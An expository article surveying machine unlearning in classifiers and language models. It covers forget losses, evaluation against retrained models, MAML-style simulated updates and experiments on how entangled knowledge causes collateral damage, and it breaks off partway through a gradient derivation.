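# Meta-learning for machine unlearning: simulated updates, feedback from retained data, and entangled knowledge

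## Machine unlearning and meta-learning: the background

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of chosen training data, or a chosen area of knowledge, from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Meta-learning, often called "learning to learn", is a family of training methods that try out a learning step, test the result, and use the test to guide training. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Cao and Yang with the concept of unlearning. Huang, Foo and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning*, claim to be the first to apply meta-learning to unlearning.

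The older reason for unlearning is legal. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased, but a model may have memorised some of the medical records or emails in its training data. Deleting them from the database then leaves traces in the model's weights. The newer reason is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A developer would like a model to do badly on this test and as well as before on everything else.

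### Why not simply retrain?

Deleting the data and retraining from scratch removes the data's influence by construction, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why it is hard to get the same result with less. Training is incremental, so every update depends on all the updates before it, and the batches come in random order. Nobody has an efficient way to compute how far one example moved the weights of a deep network, so nobody can simply subtract its effect.

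SISA training reduces how much has to be retrained after a deletion request. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model for its shard. On two simple tasks, this was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining, with less than two percentage points of accuracy lost. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained network recovered much of the lost accuracy. SISA also has to be in place before training starts, so it can't be applied to a model already trained without it.

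Hence the interest in approximate unlearning, which edits the existing weights and accepts an imperfect result. The savings can be large. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, timed several methods on a small image classifier. A few more epochs of training on the remaining data cost 0.06 of a full retraining run, and gradient ascent on the unwanted data cost 0.02. (Fisher forgetting, which adds carefully shaped noise to the weights, cost 0.9, at which point one might as well retrain.)

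Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $D_f$ is the part the model should forget, and the retain set $D_r$ is the part on which it should still perform well. In the classical setting, $D_r$ is everything in $D$ outside $D_f$. The retrained model is what the same training procedure produces from $D_r$ alone. Because training is random, matching the retrained model means matching its distribution. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when the unlearned weights have the same distribution as retrained weights, and approximate when some chosen distance between the two distributions is at most a tolerance $\tau$. The distance can be measured on the weights or on the model's behaviour.

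These definitions are looser for language models. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that the forget set need not come from the training corpus and can be any collection of texts that represents the unwanted concept. In a typical example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers and documents from the hazardous fields as the forget set, and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a retain set representing general knowledge. Nobody retrains a large language model without its biology papers to see how it would have behaved, which makes unlearning harder to score.

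### The standard objective and its forget losses

Most approximate methods minimise a weighted sum of two losses. In the form that Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, use, it is

$$\min_\theta \; L_r(\theta; D_r) + \lambda\, L_f(\theta; D_f), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the search starts from the original model's weights $\theta_0$. The retain loss $L_r$ is usually ordinary cross-entropy, that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The forget loss $L_f$ is set up so that it falls as the model forgets. Both terms should therefore be low at the end, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes harder on forgetting. Liu and colleagues put $\lambda$ on the retain term instead, as do Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, so in their papers a larger $\lambda$ means more protection. It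 is an easy thing to trip over when comparing settings.

Several choices of $L_f$ are common. Huang and colleagues use random labels: they give each forget example a label drawn at random from the full list of classes, and train the model on that label, which is usually wrong. For classifiers, Patel and Qiu use negative cross-entropy, which flips the sign of the usual loss, so that descending on it is the same as gradient ascent on the original. This is simple, but the loss has no lower bound. As the probability $\pi$ of the correct answer goes to zero, $\log \pi$ goes to minus infinity, so the optimiser can keep lowering the total loss by wrecking the model. Liu and colleagues list "catastrophic collapse" among the known failures of gradient ascent.

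Bounded losses were the response. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget examples as answers to avoid and compares the current model with the original one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\kappa}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\theta_0}}\right)^{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$, which gradient ascent uses, multiplied by $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho = (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta_0})^{\kappa}$. At the start $\rho = 1$ and the factor is 1, so the first step is exactly a gradient-ascent step. As the model forgets an example, the factor shrinks towards zero, and so does that example's effect on the update. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and normalises by the length of the answer instead.

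None of these losses has its minimum at the retrained model. A classifier that was never trained on a particular photograph of a cat will usually still classify it as a cat, because it was trained on other cats. Driving the probability of "cat" to zero on that photograph therefore overshoots the target and produces a model that training without the photograph would not have produced. The result depends heavily on $\lambda$, the step size and the stopping point, and the final value of $L_f$ is a poor measure of success.

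### Four measures, and the retrained model as the target

Work on classifiers has settled on four measures, which Jia and colleagues set out together:

- Error on the forget set, which they call unlearning accuracy: one minus the model's accuracy on $D_f$.
- Accuracy on the retain set $D_r$.
- Accuracy on a separate test set. When the task is to forget a whole class, test images of that class do not count.
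- Membership inference. An attack reads the model's confidence on each forget example and guesses whether the example was in the training data. The score is the share of forget examples that it takes for data the model never trained on.

Jia and colleagues warn that a good unlearning method comes close to the retrained model on every measure, so a higher score on the first or last of these is not necessarily better. Patel and Qiu's results for retrained models show why. Two of their datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and the third consists of celebrity faces, with each person as a class.

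| What the retrained model never saw | Error on forget set | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of CIFAR-10 | 5.19% | 100.0% | 94.26% | 13.05% |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-100 | 24.87% | 99.98% | 74.69% | 50.22% |
| 10% of the identities in the face set | 100% | 99.96% | 87.02% | 100% |

In the top row, the CIFAR-10 model trained without the forget images misclassifies 5.19% of them, close to its 5.74% error on the test set. The CIFAR-100 figures are also close, at 24.87% and 25.31%. The forget images were chosen at random, so a model trained without them should handle them like any other unseen images. An unlearning method with 60% error on CIFAR-10's forget set would therefore be badly wrong, even though the high error might look impressive. When the task is to forget whole people, 100% error is correct, because a classifier trained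 without any images of a person cannot identify them.

In the membership inference column, the attack classifies only 13% of the images as unseen for the retrained CIFAR-10 model, even though that model never saw any of them, and takes the rest for training data. The absolute score is therefore a poor measure of privacy, and only its distance from the retrained model's score is informative. A score can also be too high, as with SalUn, a method that updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. It scores 74.66% on CIFAR-100 against the retrained model's 50.22%, so the attack classifies more of the forget images as unseen than it does for a model that never saw them. *Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network* (2021) explains why this is a concern. Very high or very low attack accuracy means that the attacker can confidently pick out the forgotten data, either as members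 or as conspicuous non-members.

Patel and Qiu combine the four measures into an average gap, the mean absolute difference from the retrained model. Plain gradient ascent on a random 10% of CIFAR-10 has a gap of 4.42 points. It keeps 99.62% retain accuracy and 94.57% test accuracy because it forgets almost nothing, with an error of 0.34% on the forget set. The average gap is useful for ranking, but it doesn't show which measures are off. Two models can also agree on all four averages and still give quite different outputs on individual examples, so a small gap is weaker evidence than the distributional closeness in the formal definition.

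For hazardous knowledge in language models, the retrained model usually does not exist, so researchers instead look for lower accuracy on the WMDP questions and steady accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Yoon and colleagues think this should be called capability suppression, not unlearning. Whichever term is used, their criticism of the scoring is sound. A model that refuses every question near the topic can get a very low forget score, while a model retrained without the data would still give partly right answers from what it learned elsewhere. A developer worried about weapons may find it perfectly acceptable to suppress more than retraining would remove, but if the goal were deletion, that would count as removing too much.

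### MAML, and what unlearning takes from it

The standard objective computes the gradient of the retain loss at the current weights. At the start of unlearning, this gradient tends to be small because the original model already fits the retained data well. It therefore gives little indication of how the next forgetting step will affect that data. The step often does harm, since knowledge of the retained data and of the data to be forgotten is usually entangled, meaning that it depends on the same weights. One way to anticipate the harm is to apply the step provisionally and compute the retain loss at the updated weights. The methods for doing this come from meta-learning, which was developed for a quite different problem.

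Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted models that learn a new task from a handful of examples, such as telling five unfamiliar kinds of object apart after seeing one picture of each. Ordinary fine-tuning does this badly. Their method, MAML, looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few gradient steps on a new task will already work well. It trains on many small tasks. For task $i$ it takes an inner step on a few examples,

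$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta),$$

and then measures the loss of the adapted weights $\theta'_i$ on fresh examples from the same task. The sum of those losses over the tasks is the outer loss, and MAML changes the original weights to reduce it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i).$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The adapted weights $\theta'_i$ are temporary, and only $\theta$ is kept. Finn and colleagues describe the test error on the sampled tasks as the training error of the outer process.

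The gradient in the second formula is the meta-gradient. It is taken with respect to $\theta$, but the loss is evaluated at $\theta'_i$, which depends on $\theta$ through a gradient, so computing it in full requires second derivatives. The first-order approximation leaves them out and treats the inner change as a constant. In the five-way, one-image test on MiniImagenet, a cut-down ImageNet, Finn and colleagues got 48.70% accuracy with the full meta-gradient and 48.07% without the second derivatives. The difference was well within the error bars, and ordinary fine-tuning reached only 28.86%. Dropping the second derivatives also made the network computation about a third faster. Most of the benefit there evidently came from evaluating the gradient at $\theta'_i$. This may not hold for unlearning, because the inner and outer losses conflict there, whereas in few-shot learning they belong to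 the same task.

MAML is an instance of bilevel optimisation, in which an outer objective depends on the result of an inner optimisation. Strict bilevel optimisation solves the inner problem completely. Reisizadeh and colleagues, for example, formulate unlearning as finding the weights with the lowest retain loss among all those that minimise the forget loss. MAML takes only one or a few gradient steps on the inner problem. This takes little enough compute that it can be repeated thousands of times.

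Unlearning methods use the trial step to show how a step on one objective, forgetting or retention, affects the other. Huang and colleagues copy the current weights and take one simulated gradient step towards forgetting on the copy. They measure the copy's loss on retained data, discard the copy, and update the real weights to reduce both the forget loss and that measured loss. Patel and Qiu also adapt MAML, but take their trial step on the retain loss and evaluate the forget loss at the new point. Both methods drop the original few-shot aim of preparing the model to learn new tasks later, and instead use the outer update itself to perform the unlearning.

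The word "test" can be confusing here because the two papers use it differently. In Finn and colleagues' paper, meta-testing is the final evaluation, after training, on held-out tasks. Meta-test in Huang and colleagues' method is a step in every round of unlearning, which computes the trial copy's loss on a small sample of the retain set and uses the gradient of that loss in the next weight update. This step is unrelated to the test accuracy in the table above, and it doesn't happen when the finished model is in use.

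## Why forgetting one thing damages another: experiments on entangled knowledge

A neural network stores many facts and classes in shared weights. A classifier that learns to recognise trout develops features for fins, scales and open water, which also help it recognise sharks. A training step that makes the network worse at recognising trout changes those features, or the weights applied to them, so its predictions on sharks change too. The resulting drop in performance on retained tasks is the collateral loss of unlearning. Researchers usually attribute it to entanglement, the degree to which forgotten and retained knowledge rely on the same representations or weights.

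In the last layer of a classifier one can write the effect down exactly. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of features that the network computes for an image $x$, and let the last layer give class $k$ the score $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x)$. Now take one gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ on the weights $w_k$, to raise the loss on a forget image $x_f$ with label $y$. The scores of a retained image $x_r$ change by

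$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y)\;\phi(x_f)\cdot\phi(x_r), \qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\, p_k\;\phi(x_f)\cdot\phi(x_r) \quad (k \neq y),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gave to class $k$ on the forget image. Only $x_f$ entered the loss, yet the scores of every image that shares features with it move, in proportion to the inner product of the two feature vectors. If $x_r$ also has label $y$, the score of its correct class falls. If $x_r$ has some other label, that label's score rises and the score for $y$ falls, which may even help. So shared features do the most harm to images that also share the forget image's label. Random labels behave differently. They push $x_f$ towards a wrong class, and its neighbours in feature space drift towards that class too, whatever their own labels.

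For the network as a whole, a forgetting step $\theta - \alpha \nabla L_f$ changes the retain loss by approximately

$$-\alpha\,\nabla L_r \cdot \nabla L_f \;+\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla L_f^{\top} H_r \nabla L_f,$$

where $H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. If the inner product $\nabla L_r \cdot \nabla L_f$ is negative, the first term is positive and the retain loss rises. This is gradient conflict. But $\nabla L_r$ is close to zero at the start of unlearning, so the first term is small however much the two kinds of knowledge overlap. The early damage comes mostly from the second term, the curvature of the retain loss in the forgetting direction. An inner product near zero at the start is therefore no guarantee of safety, which is part of the case for simulated updates.

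"Entanglement" has at least three meanings in this literature. Two sets of data can be similar before any network is trained on them. A trained network can represent two sets in overlapping ways, so that their feature vectors lie close together. And the gradients of two losses can interact, so that a step on one loss changes the other. Similar data tend to produce overlapping representations, which tend to produce interacting gradients, but neither link is certain. Two networks can represent the same photographs quite differently, and overlapping features may do no harm when the labels differ, so it matters which kind of entanglement an experiment varied.

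### Similar data: invented authors in a language model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made an early observation about how forgetting some data affects similar data in a language model. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on all of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model can have learned about them only from the fine-tuning. The researchers then trained it to forget ten of the authors by combining gradient ascent on the questions about those ten with ordinary training on an equal number of questions about the others.

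During unlearning, Maini and colleagues tracked how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones on three sets of questions outside the forget set. Performance on questions about the remaining invented authors dropped sharply along with performance on the forget set, even though the method was training on samples of those questions. Performance dropped less on questions about real authors and hardly changed on general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of "knowledge entanglement". They also remark that unlearning biographies can, unsurprisingly, make a model get biographical questions about Barack Obama wrong.

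The ordering is suggestive, but the three sets differ in more than closeness of subject. The model learned all the invented authors in the same five passes of fine-tuning and in the same format, while its knowledge of real authors and world facts dates from pretraining. Recent knowledge may be more fragile. On the real authors, the model's written answers matched the correct ones less closely, but the probability it gave to the correct answers did not fall. Some of the damage was evidently to what the model writes, with less change in which answer it favours. The ranking by closeness is also the benchmark designers' own judgement, and nobody examined the model's internals to check it.

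### Overlapping representations: the Entanglement Score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, put a number on the overlap inside a classifier. They take the feature vector $\phi_i$ of every training image from the layer just before the classifier, in the original model, and compute

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r}\lVert\phi_i - \mu_r\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j \in D_f}\lVert\phi_j - \mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_r - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_f - \mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

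Here $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the mean feature vectors of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data. The numerator measures the spread within each set, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. The Entanglement Score is low when the two sets are tightly clustered and far apart, and very high when their centres nearly coincide.

The formula does not provide a way to build a forget set with a chosen score, so Zhao and colleagues used each image's distance from the overall mean $\mu$ as a proxy. They ranked all training images by this distance and used the 3,000 most distant as the low-entanglement forget set. Groups of 3,000 from further down the list became the medium and high sets. The low, medium and high sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, and about 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100.

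The experiments used a "tug-of-war" score to evaluate each unlearning algorithm, $(1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$, where each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained model on the forget, retain or test set. The score is 1 when the two models' accuracies match on all three sets.

| Algorithm | CIFAR-10: low | medium | high | CIFAR-100: low | medium | high |
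|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning at all | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.878 | 0.852 | 0.773 |
| The same, with a penalty that favours zero weights | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.867 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.666 |
| Ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 | 0.922 | 0.844 | 0.766 |
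| SCRUB (copies the original model's outputs on retained data, departs from them on forget data) | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.781 |
| Influence unlearning (estimates the effect of removing examples) | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.806 | 0.756 | 0.668 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 | 0.835 | 0.704 | 0.678 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 | 0.675 | 0.629 | 0.585 |

Every algorithm did worse as the score rose, and on CIFAR-10, SalUn and random labels, the two that assign new labels, did worst at every level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a wrong label on a forget image spreads to the retained images next to it, as the last-layer formula would predict.

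But the top row of the table is a problem for this reading, because the score also falls without any unlearning, from 0.944 on the low-entanglement forget set to 0.759 on the high-entanglement one on CIFAR-10. The retrained model gets 95.1% of the low-entanglement set right and only 77.3% of the high-entanglement set, so there is more to forget in the latter. A drop in the tug-of-war score can therefore come from too little forgetting, too much forgetting or damage to retained data, and only the last is collateral loss.

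On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored lower on the high partition than on the low one because it overshot, leaving 40.7% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. Its accuracy on retained data rose from 91.4% on the low partition to almost 100% on the high one. The random-label method lost some retained accuracy (from 95.4% to 91.9%), but overshooting also accounts for most of its drop in score. Among the other algorithms on CIFAR-10, retained accuracy differed between the low and high partitions by from almost nothing to about five points. Zhao and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately on each partition for the best overall score, so these figures also depend on the settings they ended up with.

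Memorisation is another confound. Zhao and colleagues define an example's memorisation score as the difference between how often a network classifies it correctly when trained with it and when trained without it. They show separately that most algorithms struggle to unlearn highly memorised examples, and the mean memorisation score on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.084 in the low-entanglement set to 0.390 in the high one. They argue that the two properties are distinct, since forget sets chosen by memorisation do not fall in the same order when ranked by entanglement. That is fair, but the same data count against the Entanglement Score as a general predictor. The least memorised forget set on CIFAR-10 has a score above 21,000, about thirteen times that of the "high" partition, yet it is the easiest to unlearn, since the original model gets 0.988 without any unlearning. When the two centres nearly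 coincide, the denominator becomes tiny and the score rises sharply, whether or not the set is difficult to unlearn.

### Changing the model and nothing else

The weakness of these comparisons is that the forget set changes along with the entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The forget set was all the biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth and environment formed an "adjacent" set, and the remaining articles, on subjects such as culture, geography and history, were the retain set.

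To control entanglement they repurposed an existing training method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward block. Training then treats three groups of articles differently:

- Biology articles run through the whole network, but their gradients update only the reserved weights.
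- For a random 10% of all other articles, the method sets the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass, so the rest of the network has to learn to do without them.
- The remaining 90% of other articles train all the weights in the ordinary way.

SGTM was originally meant to remove biology knowledge by deleting the reserved weights after training. Wybitul and colleagues kept those weights and used the method only to separate the two domains. Their six models used it for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. They put the ordinary steps first because scattering SGTM steps at random through training would have separated the domains strongly even at a low percentage, so the separation would not have increased gradually across the six models.

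To check that the control had worked, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over each of 1,024 test passages from each pair of domains, then compared the two resulting sets of points using Zhao and colleagues' score and two standard distances between distributions. By all three measures, biology moved away from the other domains as the share of SGTM steps grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall into two clusters of three and are less evenly spaced than their percentages suggest. The retain and adjacent sets, which SGTM treats alike, also drifted apart, but only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the medical and chemical articles contain unlabelled biology.

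Each model then went through three unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) descends on the retain loss and ascends on the forget loss, with extra weight on the tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values:

$$L_{\text{WDR}} = L_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|\theta|}\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2},$$

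where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. Representation misdirection (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP test, steers the activations of one layer towards random directions on forget texts and holds them at their old values on retain texts. None of the three trained on the adjacent articles.

The comparison measures how much each model's loss on other articles has risen by the time its biology loss has risen by 0.4. The figures below compare the models with at least 60% SGTM steps to the model with none.

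| Method | Damage to retained articles | Damage to adjacent articles |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars | Same ordering, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear ordering |

The WGA result is the most convincing. The fully entangled model had the most damage to retained knowledge at every level of forgetting, and the damage curves split into the same two clusters as the entanglement measures. RMU's factor of four matters less in practice, because its damage to retained articles was two orders of magnitude smaller than WDR's, and the model with 20% SGTM steps did about as well as the disentangled cluster. The effect under WDR may be small because its loss contains no forget data. WDR pushes the weights away from their original values in any direction that doesn't raise the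 retain loss too much, so there is no biology gradient for the overlap to redirect onto other knowledge.

Wybitul and colleagues call their result direct evidence that entanglement is one cause of the damage, but concede that a different training procedure may change other properties of the model too. The property most likely to matter here is localisation, because SGTM is designed to concentrate knowledge in particular weights. A forgetting step may do less damage in the SGTM models because the biology knowledge sits in a small reserved area where the gradient can reach it, and the distance between final-layer activations could be a by-product. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The difference may not matter to an engineer in practice, except when choosing what to measure before unlearning.

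The experiment also has two smaller weaknesses. The models start from different biology losses, so a rise of 0.4 may not remove the same amount of knowledge from each. The error bars come from repeating the unlearning with five random seeds on one trained model at each SGTM percentage, so they leave out variation between training runs. Still, the experiment removes the data and algorithm confounds of the earlier work, and the effect under WGA is large. It is by far the best evidence so far that the same forgetting request, with the same algorithm, can do several times as much damage to one model as to another.

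### Forgetting aquarium fish and keeping the other fish

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, tested data more closely related than biology and geography, with a forget set whose nearest neighbours share its label. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, such as "fish". Their classifier, a ResNet-18 (a standard small image network), predicts only the broad class. It has to stop classifying images of aquarium fish as fish, but still classify the four other kinds of fish correctly. By the last-layer formula, this is the worst possible arrangement, because the forgotten and retained images have similar features and the same label.

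Cheng and colleagues therefore split the retain set into an adjacent set, which contains the four other fish classes, and a remote set, which contains the remaining 95 classes. The fish classes make up about 4% of the retain set, so an average over all of it would hide almost all the damage to them.

Their method has two stages. In stage one it raises the forget loss as far as it can under the constraint that the remote retain loss stays at its original value. With $c(\theta) = L_{\text{rem}}(\theta) - L_{\text{rem}}(\theta_0)$ as the violation of the constraint, each step descends on

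$$-L_f(\theta) + \lambda\, c(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,c(\theta)^2$$

and then updates $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu\, c(\theta)$. (In this formula $L_f$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the forget set, capped at 10 per image, so forgetting means making it large.) The protection weight $\lambda$ grows for as long as the remote classes are suffering, and nobody has to choose it in advance. Nothing protects the other fish at this stage, and the model gives up on fish altogether: accuracy on the adjacent training images falls to 0.1%.

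Stage two restores performance on the other fish. It takes the gradient of the adjacent retain loss and removes the part that lies in the plane spanned by the forget gradient and the remote retain gradient. A small step against what remains of the gradient lowers the adjacent loss and, to first order, leaves the forget and remote retain losses unchanged. This works whenever the adjacent gradient has some component outside that plane, which is nearly always the case in a network with millions of weights.

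Holding the *mean* forget loss constant was too weak a constraint. As the network relearned the other fish, it also began to classify the aquarium fish that most resemble them correctly, while its loss on the rest rose even higher and kept the mean unchanged. In this way, 18.87% of the forget images were classified correctly again. Cheng and colleagues therefore also hold the distribution of the losses constant. They sort the current per-image losses, $\bar a_1 \le \dots \le \bar a_N$, and those from the end of stage one, $\bar b_1 \le \dots \le \bar b_N$. They then add the mean squared difference $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\bar a_i - \bar b_i)^2$, a squared Wasserstein-2 distance, to the quantity whose gradient they project out. They also prove a bound on how many forget images can be classified correctly again. With 20 classes, equal weight on the mean and the distance, and every forget image at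 a loss of 10 after stage one, the bound is about 2%, provided that the protected quantity stays fixed.

The table gives accuracy on the aquarium-fish images in the forget set itself and on test images of everything else.

| Method | Aquarium fish (forget set) | Four other fish classes (test) | Other 95 classes (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.99% | 80.00% | 85.33% |
| Retrained model | 38.40% | 83.92% | 83.37% |
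| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 76.67% | 77.83% | 83.89% |
| Gradient ascent | 70.53% | 59.00% | 80.57% |
| Munba (bargains between the two objectives) | 33.80% | 69.75% | 75.32% |
| SCRUB | 4.47% | 54.75% | 75.42% |
| SalUn | 3.20% | 34.90% | 71.78% |
| GDR (corrects conflicting gradients) | 4.87% | 22.33% | 79.93% |
| DELETE (distillation that separates forgetting from retention) | 0.00% | 2.83% | 82.09% |
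| Cheng and colleagues | 0.00% | 78.17% | 81.10% |

DELETE does slightly better than the two-stage method on the 95 remote classes, but it leaves the model unable to recognize the other fish. An average over all the retained classes would hide this damage. GDR is designed to correct gradient conflict, yet it still loses most of its performance on the other fish, so correcting that conflict does not by itself protect neighbouring classes. The two-stage method loses 1.83 points on the other fish and takes 14.2 minutes, compared with 70.1 minutes for retraining.

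Cheng and colleagues' algorithm offers a much better trade-off than competing methods, but their experiments do not fully support their conclusion that it "successfully circumvents the trade-off between forgetting and retention". Without the Wasserstein term, the method reaches 87.00% accuracy on test images of the other fish but still classifies 14.33% of the aquarium-fish test images as fish. Adding the term lowers those figures to 78.17% and 2.33%, so forgetting improves by 12 points while accuracy on the other fish falls by nearly nine. The same trade-off appears when the forget set is bees among insects. On a harder task with celebrity faces, where the model has to forget older women without glasses and keep other women from the same class, the method leaves 25.48% test accuracy on the forget set and reduces accuracy on the other women from 89.93% to 75.05%.

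The second stage also contributes less than one might expect. In a control experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran only stage one, with the constraint on the whole retain set, including the other fish. The resulting model scored 72.75% on the other fish and still classed 5.00% of the aquarium-fish test images as fish. (The row labels in their table contradict their text, but the numbers fit only the text's description.) A single constrained stage with an adaptive weight therefore beats every competing method that forgets to a similar degree. Much of the damage in the older methods probably came from badly balanced losses, some of it wrongly attributed to entanglement.

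### Accidents of representation and real dependence

Some of the fish damage depends on the network. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger vision transformer, using the same photographs, labels and algorithm, SCRUB cut test accuracy on aquarium fish to 3.00% and lost only about two points on the other fish, compared with 25 on the ResNet-18. The comparison needs some caution because the two networks differ in much besides entanglement, and the fine-tuning row in the transformer's table repeats the ResNet-18 figures exactly, which looks like a copying error. Still, this result and the Wikipedia experiment both indicate that much of the collateral loss depends on the model's particular weights and would not occur with a different set.

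The retrained model helps identify which damage is avoidable. It has never seen the forget set, so if it does well on a retained task, the task does not depend on the forgotten data, and at least one set of weights can do the task without having learned that data. The retrained model classifies 83.92% of the other fish correctly, slightly more than the original model, so recognizing them does not depend on having seen the aquarium fish. The invented authors in TOFU are an even clearer case. One made-up biography implies nothing about another, so any damage unlearning does to knowledge of the remaining authors comes only from how the network stores it, and a better method could in principle avoid it.

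Dependence can also run the other way, when the retained knowledge implies the forgotten item. The retrained model has never seen an aquarium fish, yet it classifies 38.4% of them as fish because it has learned what fish look like from other fish. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the forget set is dogs and the broad class is mammals, the retrained model classifies 62.8% of the dogs as mammals. Lowering these figures to 0% takes more than removing data. The model has to learn an exception ("fish, but not this kind"), and to apply it, the model must still be able to tell aquarium fish from other fish. With 20 classes, blind guessing would be right 5% of the time, so a score of 0.00% on the forget set means that the model is recognising those images and avoiding the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues say openly that they chose to minimise accuracy instead of matching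 the retrained model. The remaining conflict with the other fish therefore comes at least partly from the 0% target, and no rearrangement of the representation would remove it entirely.

Their experiment on toxic language shows the opposite case, in which forgetting and retention did not conflict. They trained a classifier on data in which every toxic sentence about LGBTQ people was labeled "normal", then tried to undo the effect on those sentences without making the classifier worse at recognizing harmless sentences about the same group. The two kinds of sentence were close in subject, but the false labels had created the entanglement. The retrained model could separate them because it had learned the difference from sentences about other groups. It classified only 8.6% of the toxic sentences as normal and 93.7% of the harmless ones correctly, compared with 11.95% and 88.88% for the two-stage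 method.

Hazardous knowledge probably contains both kinds of dependence. Knowing how a virus enters a cell helps people design both vaccines and weapons, so a model that has truly lost this knowledge will do worse at both. But a model that keeps enough general virology may be able to work it out again. Wybitul and colleagues trained a small model without the biology articles and used it to decide when to stop unlearning. Its loss on the medical articles would be the natural estimate of how much damage to medical knowledge is unavoidable when a model forgets biology. Nobody has such a reference for a large commercial model, so when unlearning lowers the model's score on ordinary biology questions, its developer cannot tell how much of the drop a better method would have prevented.

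## What a one-step simulated update adds to the gradient

The standard objective evaluates the forget loss and the retain loss at the same weights. A simulated update evaluates one of them after a trial step on the other. If the trial step is a forgetting step of size $\alpha$, the method minimises

$$L_f(\theta) + L_r(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_f(\theta).$$

The objective differs from the plain sum $L_f + L_r$ only in its retain loss, which is computed after one simulated forgetting step.

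### Deriving the gradient product

For a small $\alpha$, a first-order Taylor expansion around $\theta$ gives

$$L_r(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_f) \approx L_r - \alpha\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r,$$

where everything on the right is taken at $\theta$. Minimising the trial loss therefore lowers the retain loss, as before, and also raises the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. Patel and Qiu exchange the roles of the two losses, which gives

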